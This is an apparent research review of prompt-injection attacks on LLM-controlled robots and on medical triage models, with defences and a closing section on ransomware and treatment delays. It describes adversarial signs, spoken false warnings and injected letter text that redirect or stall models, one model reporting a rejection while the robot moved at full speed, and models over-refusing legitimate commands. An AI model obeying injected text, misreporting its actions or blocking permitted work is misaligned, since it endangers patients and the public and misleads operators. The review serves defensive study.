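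The table gives typical times for four systems. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes Helix, which controls humanoid robots. *NebulaVLA* (2026) and *RoboMATCH* (2026) present systems for handling objects, and *LISN* (2025) presents a mobile robot that follows instructions in plain language.

| System | Planner, per answer | Faster part, per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.11 to 0.14 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
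| *NebulaVLA* | About 0.1 seconds | About 0.05 seconds |
| *LISN* | 7.1 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| *RoboMATCH* | 28 seconds | 0.28 seconds (a monitoring check) |

The fast controller in *LISN* is conventional software that steers around obstacles using a laser range sensor. In Helix and *NebulaVLA*, the fast controller is a trained model, so it can't guarantee safety as a fixed rule can. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which separate software predicts whether each proposed move would break a safety limit and changes or replaces the move before it happens. This software does the same job as the fast path in trading.

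Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested what happens when the language model has to apply the safety limits itself. Its instructions limited the robot to 30% of full speed when a person was within a metre and required it to stop when a person was within half a metre. Other rules covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the work area. Each model received 500 text commands with simulated sensor readings.

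| Model | Violations | Median time per command |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 4.9 seconds |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 4.4 seconds |
| Qwen3 8B, on a local computer | 156 | 1.3 seconds |

The fastest model was by far the least safe, and it was still much too slow for an emergency stop, which a certified safety system triggers within milliseconds. In one case, GPT-4o-mini reported rejecting a command while the robot moved at the full requested speed. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that ordinary code should enforce all such limits.

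### Signs that redirected drones and cars

A fast controller can stop a vehicle from hitting something, but it can't detect whether the planner has chosen the right destination. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked the planner with signs. Their attacker can place a sign in the camera's view but can't tamper with the vehicle or its software. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and its model's standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand.

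A program searched for sign wording and appearance that worked across many pictures of a scene. Burbano and colleagues then tested the signs on pictures the program had not used, running each test on both GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
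|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Find a particular police car from a drone | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Choose a driving action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Stop a real robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Stop a real robotic car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The signs had much less effect on InternVL, partly because it often gave the attacker's answer even when there was no sign. The highest success rate on the pictures used to design the signs was 92.5%, for tracking, although the paper's introduction gives 95.5%.

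In the driving test, the model picked an action, such as stopping or turning, in response to road scenes. For the last two tests, Burbano and colleagues put a second robotic car in front of the first, so the correct command was to stop. They printed the signs on paper and varied the lighting and the positions of the car and the sign. GPT-4o read the sign and identified that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

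They also ran the landing task as a full simulated flight. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with a sign.

A separate braking system with a range sensor would probably have prevented the car's collision. It would not have helped the drone that followed the wrong car, because following that car was physically safe. The landing is harder to judge, since a sensor might detect debris on a roof but not a weak surface.

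Vehicles can't ignore all text, because they need to read road signs and notices about closed loading docks. A filter for commands would also miss some of these attacks, because the landing sign made a false statement about the roof, like false news in a trading agent's feed. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies the same idea to robot arms, using written notes in their workspace.

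### Attacks through speech, sensors and route instructions

Two papers tested other inputs. In *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), the attacker tried to send a small simulated robot to the wrong zone. In *PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker added text to the inputs of two navigation agents, one for indoor routes and one for an outdoor drone.

| Study and input | Models | What counted as success | Success rate |
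|---|---|---|---|
| Dorzhiev, text | Five | Robot goes to the attacker's zone | 84% on average |
| Dorzhiev, speech | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Robot goes to the attacker's zone | 97% to 100% |
| Dorzhiev, false range readings | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Robot turns or stops | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, indoor | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Agent fails its task | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues, outdoor | Not stated | Agent fails its task | 100% |

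The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because making an agent fail is easier than sending it to a chosen place. The indoor agent also performed poorly without an attack. On GPT-3.5, it scored 14 out of 100 for reaching its target efficiently, compared with 4 under attack. Reminding the agent of its original goal lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 69%.

In Dorzhiev's text tests, two models never obeyed an open instruction to change course but always obeyed the same instruction in two other formats. A model that passes one such test may therefore still be easy to redirect. Dorzhiev also built a filter that blocked the original attacks but let through 10% of 570 disguised ones.

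An attacker needs access to the robot's internal network to send the false range readings. With that access, the attacker could often drive the wheels directly, but false readings are harder to detect afterwards because the logs show a robot reacting sensibly to obstacles. The same attack could also work against a conventional controller that uses the same sensor.

### False warnings that keep a robot stopped

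An attacker can disrupt deliveries without making a robot do anything dangerous. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated an attacker who hides a cheap loudspeaker near a robot and broadcasts short safety warnings. They gave four models pictures of household scenes, a task and a transcript of what the robot had heard.

A single warning that used the most effective phrases stopped the robot 38% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Three different warnings stopped it 79% to 98% of the time, and were much more effective than the same warning repeated three times. The models seemed to treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, although the warnings all came from the same attacker.

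Telling the models to distrust everything they heard cut the attacks' average success rate from 68% to 12%. But with that instruction, every model responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. One model also kept pausing to acknowledge the warnings instead of working, though it often paused without an attack too.

A robot that stops whenever it is unsure is therefore easy to disable, and the problem grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose a company has 60 delivery robots and three remote operators, who each take three minutes to check and restart a stopped robot, so together they can restart 60 an hour. If false warnings stop each moving robot twice an hour, the operators can keep only about 30 moving, and at six stops an hour, only 10. Steinberg and Gal point out that an attacker who compromised a shared speech-recognition service could reach a whole fleet at once.

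Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a drone whose battery is running out can't hover until an operator is free.

An attacker can also delay a robot by making its model think for too long. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) recommends a time limit, after which the robot falls back on a smaller model or a shorter answer. If the robot stopped instead, the attacker would still have delayed it.

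Models can be too cautious even without an attacker. In a simulation by Bajrami and colleagues, a larger Qwen model broke none of the safety rules but refused 62% of commands.

A better rule would be for the robot to stop at once, then use other sensors to check whether it can continue. In the experiment, a false warning of an overheating motor worked more often than one of a spill, which the camera could check. A temperature sensor could check the motor in seconds. If that took ten seconds, two false warnings an hour would delay each robot by only 20 seconds. Some hazards, such as a gas leak, may still need a person to check them, so an attacker could switch to false warnings about those.

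### Checking each action against a signed mission

Another defence is to fix the robot's task before it sets out. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) give the example of a hospital robot carrying medicine to a nurses' station. On the way, it reads a notice saying the station is closed and deliveries should go elsewhere. The new route is safe, so a safety check would allow it, but nobody has authorised the change.

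Their design works as follows:

1. Software turns the operator's request into a list of permitted actions, objects, places and limits, with an expiry time. The operator confirms the list and signs it digitally.
2. The language model proposes each action.
3. Ordinary code compares the action with the signed list. Text from a camera or microphone can't change the list.
4. A separate check decides whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both checks pass.

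Chepuri and Srivastava made 240 attempts to change a mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 19% of the attempts made on it and Qwen2.5 7B with 72%, which produced 109 unauthorised actions in total. The code rejected all 109. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions, but seven is too few to estimate how often it would wrongly block real work.

They give a formula that adds up the delay from each step, but they report no measured times. Most of the steps compare values, as a broker's pre-trade checks do, and the robot needs to verify the signature only once per mission, so the delay should be far shorter than a call to a language model. But if the station really is closed, the robot has to wait for the operator to sign a new mission, which could take minutes.

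Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured delays for other robot guards in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They gave a simulated household robot disguised harmful instructions, and 48% of these led to the harmful result without a guard.

| Guard | Delay per task | Harmful results | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | Almost none | 36% | 3% |
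| Llama Guard 3 Vision, one check of the written instruction | Under 1 second | 20% | 3% |
| RoboSafe, a language model reviews each action | 22.8 seconds | 6% | 91% |

RoboSafe stopped almost everything, so its low rate of harm is misleading. Llama Guard missed more attacks when it was given the camera image as well as the text, so showing a guard a sign doesn't ensure that it will detect an attack written there.

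A signed mission also leaves several attacks possible. It would block a sign that changes the delivery address, but not one that tells a van to drive on when it should stop, because driving forward is part of the job. Only the separate safety check could catch that. If the robot's software mistakes one room or package for another, the code may approve the wrong delivery. The list can also be incomplete. In an early test, it lacked a condition about low battery, so the code let a robot return to base when it shouldn't have.

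False warnings remain a problem too. Chepuri and Srivastava describe them as a kind of attack but report no test of them. An attacker who keeps getting the model to propose forbidden actions could also leave the robot standing still while the code rejects each one.

### How close the experiments are to real fleets

The systems in the experiments most resemble machines in which a general-purpose model reads text or hears speech and chooses what to do. Steinberg and Gal say that robots from Unitree, Figure, Tesla and 1X work this way, but did not test any of these robots. Burbano and colleagues used off-the-shelf models partly because several commercial drone controllers can run them.

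Many working fleets navigate differently. Warehouse robots have traditionally followed routes set by central software, and driverless trucks have relied on laser sensors, radar and stored maps as well as cameras. A paper sign can't alter a stored map or a distance reading, so an operator can't use the success rates to estimate how often a sign would redirect such a truck. The risk would rise if the operator let a language model change the route based on camera images.

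Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet tested their defence on a robot or in a full simulator, where it would have to cope with sensor errors and changing conditions. Many of the models used in these attacks are old, and newer ones may be less likely to follow malicious signs. But if newer models are better at reading text, that could make them more vulnerable. GPT-4o was easier to redirect than InternVL on new pictures, and Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better at recognising text.

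## Prompt injection against medical models used for triage and urgent advice

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A language model can help by reading referral letters, earlier notes and the patient's own account. But anyone who can add a sentence to that text may be able to make a patient look less ill. The attacks below were experiments on invented or exam-based cases, so they put no patients at risk.

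### What emergency services use

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to level 5 (needs little more than an examination). Some of the nurses who assign these levels use software such as TriageGO, developed at Johns Hopkins, which suggests a level based on vital signs and medical history. The nurse makes the final decision. Hospitals also use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note for the clinician to correct and sign. In Copenhagen, software has analysed emergency calls and alerted the call-taker to signs of cardiac arrest.

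A person makes the decision in each of these uses. TriageGO and the Copenhagen software are also each trained for a single task, so they would not follow a written instruction, although false data could still make their output wrong.

Much of the evidence on general-purpose language models comes from written cases and past records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the records of 39,375 emergency patients. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, 23 models judged the urgency of referrals, and the best performed about as well as people do in published studies. That paper defers study of under-triage, which means giving an urgent patient too low a priority, and of the human oversight needed to contain that risk.

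Tests that use complete records make triage easier than it is in practice. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models a conversation between a nurse and a patient piece by piece, and asked for an urgency level at five points. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 is chance, three clinicians scored 0.89 to 0.93 and the best model scored 0.295. The models tended to stick with the first complaint they read. If they treat a referral letter the same way, a false opening line could outweigh what the patient says later.

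The public already gets urgent medical advice from a model with no clinician involved. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites company figures of around 40 million US adults using it for health advice each day. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test, which did not involve an attacker. Doctors wrote 60 cases and varied each one in 16 ways. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the tool under-triaged 52% of true emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of failing breathing it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

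### One patient and one false line

Suppose a family doctor sends a 61-year-old woman with chest tightness and sweating to an emergency department. An attacker who has broken into the practice's email account adds a line to the referral letter: "Discussed with cardiology. Muscular pain, suitable for routine review."

A model reads the letter before the woman arrives and suggests triage level 4 instead of level 2, which would have given her one of the next free beds. The triage nurse has 20 people waiting, finds a nearly normal pulse and blood pressure, and accepts the suggestion. Three hours later the woman collapses. The hospital's log contains the letter, a score that fits it and the nurse's confirmation, but nothing that suggests an attack.

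The false line is an information injection, like the fake news that misled trading agents. It contains no command, so a filter for commands would not catch it. Medical papers usually use "prompt injection" for both injected information and injected commands.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Better* that medical notes often contain text copied from earlier notes and other systems, and that a model may also read documents from outside the record. An attacker who controls any of these sources can inject instructions without access to the practice's email account.

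### How easily false text changes medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, staged 216 conversations between a simulated patient and a model, half of them with an attack. The 12 scenarios concerned treatments rather than triage. In one, a patient taking a type of antidepressant needed pain relief, and the attacker promoted an opioid that can be deadly in combination with it. For the most dangerous drugs, the injected text included invented studies or guidelines.

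The attacks produced the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. They succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and 83% of the time against Claude 3 Haiku. In 69% of the attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation was still there two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

These were small, cheap models, so Lee, Jun and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Malicious code in the patient's browser added hidden text to the first message to get the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack worked in 14 of 15 attempts. With one scenario and five attempts per model, the test shows that the attack is possible but gives only a rough idea of how often it would work.

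*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test on newer models. It adds a false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. The 11 model setups tested answered 71% of the original questions correctly and 38% of the altered ones. The attack succeeded, turning a right answer into a wrong one, 51.5% of the time. With reasoning turned up, the success rate was 36% for GPT-5.4, 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning made GPT and Claude slightly harder to mislead but made Gemini easier to mislead.

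Much depended on who appeared to be speaking:

| How the false sentence was presented | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| As a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure | 69.5% |
| As a plain statement of fact | 65.2% |
| As the patient's own belief | 18.5% |

The models were therefore fairly good at resisting misleading claims from patients but poor at resisting them in paperwork. An attacker who can alter a referral letter has a much better chance of misleading a model than a patient who exaggerates or plays down symptoms, because a line in a letter has a more persuasive form.

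Warning the models that added text might be false lowered the attacks' success rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more, cutting the rate on the hardest set of questions from 81.5% to 16.1%. The model can look up a guideline that the false sentence misstates, but it can't use web search to check whether a cardiologist had discussed this woman's case.

Zhou and colleagues also asked a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers to review 89 answers that models gave to altered questions. The panel found that 38% of these answers were wrong, had absorbed the false claim and could cause serious harm. The 38% isn't a rate for all attacks, because 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, a far higher share than in the benchmark as a whole.

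### Counting severe harm separately from attack success

Some successful attacks matter much less than others. A model might cite a false source but still send the patient to hospital. The *MPIB* benchmark (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) therefore scores each answer from 0 to 4 for clinical harm. It counts a score of 2 or more as a successful attack and 3 or more as severe harm.

The benchmark contains 9,697 cases covering medical explanations, drug doses, emergency triage and guidelines. Most are harmless or borderline questions, which help show whether a defence blocks legitimate use. Only 1,226 are attacks, of which 644 have the malicious text in the user's question (direct attacks) and 582 have it in a document that the model retrieves (indirect attacks).

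Lee, Jang and Choi tested 13 open models. The table shows four of them without added defences.

| Model | Direct: success | Direct: severe harm | Indirect: success | Indirect: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78% | 66% | 53% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 87% | 59% | 38% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 75% | 67% | 56% | 27% |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 97% | 94% | 81% | 53% |

Indirect attacks succeeded about equally often against Qwen and Llama, but Llama gave severely harmful answers almost five times as often, a difference a hospital would miss if it compared only success rates. Medical training did not reliably protect models. Emergency triage was consistently among the tasks most vulnerable to direct attack.

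The absolute figures should be treated with caution because another language model scored the answers, and 27% of its verdicts on attacks were unreadable. Lee, Jang and Choi counted these as the worst outcome, which is sensible for safety but raises the reported rates. The increase is probably largest for direct attacks, because several models' rates of severe harm under indirect attack are too low to include many unreadable verdicts. The number of verdicts also implies that each model faced only 131 attacks in each setup, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

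Filtering instructions out of the user's question reduced severe harm from direct attacks, but no defence brought the rate below 50% for any model. Some defences also made models refuse harmless questions more often. For Meditron 70B, a combined defence raised the rate of these refusals from 16% to 34%. When a model refuses a question in urgent care, the patient has to wait while someone answers it another way.

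Sakib and colleagues later ran the 582 indirect attacks on newer open models. Without a defence, Qwen3.8-27B gave harmful answers in 29% of cases. A team of agents did so in 27% of cases when it ran on Qwen and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. These rates are lower than the earlier ones, but a different model scored the answers, so the drop may overstate how much safer the newer models are.

None of these injection studies tested GPT-6 or Claude 5 models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on urgent cases that included some misleading cues, but those cues were part of the cases, not inserted by an attacker.

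### Why a team of agents can be fooled together

Some medical systems have several agents discuss a case. Sakib and colleagues tested two such systems to see whether discussion would expose a false passage. MDAgents sends simple cases to a single agent and complex ones to a team, while MedAgents has specialist agents discuss every case until they agree. They used 591 questions from US medical licensing exams, and each attack added one passage arguing for a wrong answer. An attack counted as successful only if the system switched from the right answer to the attacker's.

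| System | No defence | Best existing defence | Sakib and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, Qwen3.8 | 29% | 14% | 4% |
| MDAgents, Qwen3.8 | 27% | 15% | 4% |
| MedAgents, Qwen3.8 | 22% | 10% | 4% |
| One agent, Llama 3.3 | 52% | 18% | 6% |
| MDAgents, Llama 3.3 | 61% | 24% | 7% |

Discussion among the agents helped Qwen teams a little but made Llama teams worse. The other agents could rarely outvote a deceived one, because they all read the same altered record. Attacks raised the share of cases in which most of a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer from about a fifth to almost two-thirds. Under attack, that wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's.

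The models could usually recognise the false passage when asked about it separately. In cases where a system had followed the passage, the same model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time when asked to check it against the patient's symptoms and test results. Sakib and colleagues built their defence on this:

1. After the system has decided, a small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding (a symptom, examination result or test result) or a judgment (a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction).
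2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgments support the decision. If none do, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge.
4. Software removes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again.

In the invented case, "muscular pain, suitable for routine review" is a judgment that the 61-year-old woman's chest tightness and sweating do not support. The defence would probably remove it, which would return her to level 2.

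The attacker could get round this by writing a false finding instead, such as "ECG and heart enzymes normal this morning". The defence treats findings as true, and Sakib and colleagues exclude altered findings from its scope. *Multi model assurance analysis* put one invented test, physical sign or condition into each of 300 case descriptions. Sakib and colleagues cite it as evidence that models accept such details. A hospital can guard against false test results by taking results directly from the laboratory's system and ignoring copies in letters, but it can't do that for a symptom that only the family doctor saw.

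The defence also removes some correct judgments. When Sakib and colleagues added a correct expert note to each exam question, accuracy rose from 89% to 98%, but with the defence it was only 93%. On the hardest questions, where a specialist's letter is most useful, correct notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the defence cut it to 52% because the checking model could not confirm information it lacked.

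An attacker that could rewrite its passage up to five times after seeing the system's answer also did better, succeeding 27% to 35% of the time despite the defence. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) likewise let software adapt its pressure on a model over several rounds. The typical model abandoned 94% of its correct answers, and even the most robust of the older models they tested abandoned 69%. An attacker who can add only one line to one letter, and never sees the score, cannot practise this way without a copy of the hospital's system.

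### Why limiting an agent's access does not protect the diagnosis

Security advice for agents usually starts with giving them as little access as possible. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested this advice on an application that writes hospital reports, using five small models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The original design gave one agent every tool and all the data. The new design divided the work among several agents with restricted tools and built their prompts on the server.

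The new design cut the success rate of attacks aimed at stealing data, misusing tools or replacing the report from 22% to 2.5%. But attacks that used false text in the clinical notes to change a Covid-19 diagnosis succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts before the redesign and 22 of 30 after. An agent that already writes diagnoses needs no extra access to write a wrong one. Two attacks written as doctors' notes, each giving a specific probability of Covid-19, succeeded against every model in both designs.

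*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine. Text planted in a simulated law firm's own files redirected an agent 64% of the time, compared with 18% for text planted in a financial agent's environment, mostly on web pages. Instructions from senior colleagues would be normal in the legal agent's files, just as doctors' opinions are normal in the patient notes a hospital agent reads.

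Kearns suggests that ordinary code should write test results into the report after the model has finished, so that injected text can't change them. The code would then flag any summary that disagreed with the results. Kearns did not test this defence. It would protect a diagnosis based on a measurement, but it would be less useful for triage, where the urgency level often depends on a description of pain.

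### Why under-triage is harder to notice than a wrong dose

Software can compare the dose in a drug order with a safe range. If an agent orders ten times the usual dose of morphine, a hard limit can reject the order, and a pharmacist or nurse may also spot it. If the patient still receives the drug and reacts to it, there is a record of when it was given.

A range check cannot reject a wrongly assigned level 4, because that urgency level is right for many patients. The harm comes from missed or delayed care, such as a heart test that nobody orders for three hours. When the patient gets worse, staff may reasonably blame the illness.

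Ordinary triage errors also make an attack harder to detect. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million US emergency visits in which staff assigned the wrong triage level to about 33% of the most urgent patients. Suppose a department sees 20 such patients a day and assigns the wrong level to an average of 6.7. If errors occur independently, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 2.1. An attacker who causes one extra error a day would need about 40 days to push the cumulative total three standard deviations above its expected value. Even then, the department could detect the rise only if it later determined how urgent each patient had really been.

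This also makes public records of harm hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of problems with AI, includes Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), but that article describes research on injection attacks, not an injured patient. A real case would enter such a database only if someone recognised the attack. In the invented case, a hospital review would probably find a misleading letter and a busy nurse, and would discover the attack only if someone compared the letter with the family doctor's own copy.

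### Whether a clinician would catch the error

The injection experiments measured what models answered, not what staff then did, so they can't confirm or refute the argument hospitals can make that a clinician always checks. Research on other kinds of automated advice offers some evidence, but its findings are mixed.

Staff often disregard warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Blomberg and colleagues tested the Copenhagen call software in a randomised trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. Call-takers who saw its alerts recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests it had detected, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about one alert in eight was for a real cardiac arrest, so call-takers had good reason not to rely on them.

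But people can follow a wrong suggestion when it looks like a normal result. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. This was a reading exercise, not an emergency. Time pressure could make the effect stronger, and *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) notes that triage by people varies more when they are busy or short of information.

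A falsely low urgency level would look to the nurse like an ordinary suggestion, the kind of advice that misled the radiologists. A security warning about the letter would be one more alert, and the nurse might well override it.

A clinician's check is also more useful when the clinician can get information that the attacker doesn't control. The triage nurse can look at the woman, ask about the pain and order a heart tracing. A specialist who ranks referrals from a desk has only the letter that misled the model. An emergency call-taker is between the two, because they can question the caller but can't examine the patient.

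A department can make the nurse's check more independent by having the nurse record a triage level before the model's suggestion appears. If the two differ, the patient gets the more urgent level until a second person has reviewed the case. This adds no time when they agree, but the software no longer saves the nurse any work.

The letter needs another safeguard, because the nurse has usually read it too. Software could run the model twice, once with only the nurse's measurements and the patient's own account, and once with the letter added. Ordinary code would accept a higher urgency level from the second run immediately, but a lower one only after someone had phoned the family doctor on a number the hospital already had. If 40 patients a day arrive with letters, and one letter in ten lowers the level, staff would make four calls a day.

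Under this rule, some patients whose letters correctly rule out danger would be seen sooner than they need to be, and others would wait longer as a result. An attacker could also use false letters to raise many patients' levels and fill the queue, although a nurse who examines those patients might notice. The call would not delay the woman with chest pain, because she would already be at level 2 while staff waited for an answer.

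## Hospital ransomware and emergency overrides: what delay costs patients

False text in a referral letter and a slow security check can both harm a patient by delaying treatment. Some of the best evidence on delay comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals. These attacks hit ordinary computer systems, not AI agents, but they show what happens to patients when software that staff rely on stops working. Hospitals also have long experience with overrides, which let staff bypass a lock or warning in an emergency. Overrides save time, but staff can start using them every day.

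### What a minute or an hour costs

Cardiac arrest leaves the least time. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting survival from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, studied 1,667 patients in King County, Washington, and fitted a formula to their survival:

survival in % = 67 − 2.3 × (minutes to CPR) − 1.1 × (minutes to first shock) − 2.1 × (minutes to advanced care)

Times in the formula start at collapse, and advanced care includes drugs and a breathing tube. Suppose a bystander starts CPR after two minutes, and paramedics give a shock after eight and advanced care after ten. The formula gives a 33% chance of survival. If the agent dispatching the ambulance waits two minutes for a person's approval, the chance falls to 26%. A two-second check would lower it by about 0.1 percentage points.

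The study covered only patients whose heart rhythm a shock could correct. It was also observational, and patients who wait longer for an ambulance may differ in other ways, so delay may not explain the whole decline.

For stroke, Emberson, Lees and colleagues (2014) pooled nine randomised trials of a clot-dissolving drug. When treatment began within three hours, 33% of patients given the drug recovered with little or no disability, compared with 23% of those not given it. Between three and four and a half hours, the figures were 35% and 30%, so the benefit roughly halved. The trials assigned the drug at random but not the time of treatment, so the effect of delay is less certain than the effect of the drug. Meretoja and colleagues (2014) combined trial results with records of Australian and Finnish patients and estimated that each minute saved gives a patient 1.8 more days of healthy life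 on average, with a range of 0.9 to 2.7.

Studies disagree on how much delaying antibiotics harms patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kumar and colleagues (2006) studied patients with septic shock, the most severe form, and found that survival fell by an average of 7.6% for each hour without effective antibiotics after blood pressure dropped. Seymour and colleagues (2017) found a much smaller effect in about 49,000 New York patients with all degrees of sepsis. The odds of death rose by 4% for each hour of delay, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to a death rate of 23%. In a Dutch trial by Alam and colleagues (2018), ambulance crews gave one group antibiotics about an hour and a half before the other group received them in hospital, and 8% of each group died. Few of those patients were in shock. A ten-minute check on an antibiotic order would therefore probably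 do little harm to most patients with sepsis, but it could do more harm to a patient in shock.

### Ambulances diverted in San Diego

On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego health system with four hospitals. Staff lost access to electronic records and imaging systems and went back to paper, and ambulances took patients elsewhere. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two nearby hospitals that were not attacked. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) later counted cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals.

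| At the two nearby hospitals | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Cardiac arrests outside hospital | 10 | 22 | 12 |

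The nearby hospitals did not treat stroke patients more slowly, although they had twice as many. The median time from arrival to a brain scan was 19 minutes before the attack and 18 during it. But these times start at arrival, so they leave out any extra minutes in the ambulance.

Dameff and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out other causes, such as the season or a change in infections. Daily visits were still well above their earlier level after the attacked hospitals had recovered, so the attack may not explain the whole increase.

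The cardiac-arrest results are more alarming but rest on very few patients. Among patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function before the attack, 1 of 22 during it and 5 of 12 afterwards. If one more patient had recovered well during the attack, the difference from the weeks before would not have been statistically significant on an exact test. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer ambulance journeys or crowded emergency departments could have caused the worse outcomes, but they lacked complete data on journey times and on whether bystanders had given CPR.

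Cardiac arrests across the county rose only from 225 to 258, which could be chance, so most of the extra cases at the two hospitals were probably patients whom ambulances would normally have taken to the hospitals that were attacked.

### Deaths in the attacked hospitals

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) measures how ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 affected the US hospitals they hit, using claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks.

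Comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because patients who are in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home. Neprash and colleagues therefore compared the gap between these two groups at attacked hospitals with the same gap at other hospitals:

effect of the attack = (death rate of patients in hospital when it began − death rate of those who had already left) − (the same difference at hospitals not under attack)

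The in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on which hospitals served as the comparison. The usual rate was about 3.7%, so the relative rise was 34% to 38%, or roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients. The uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, and that estimate falls just short of statistical significance when the two largest attacks are excluded. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, cite a resulting total of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, about one a month.

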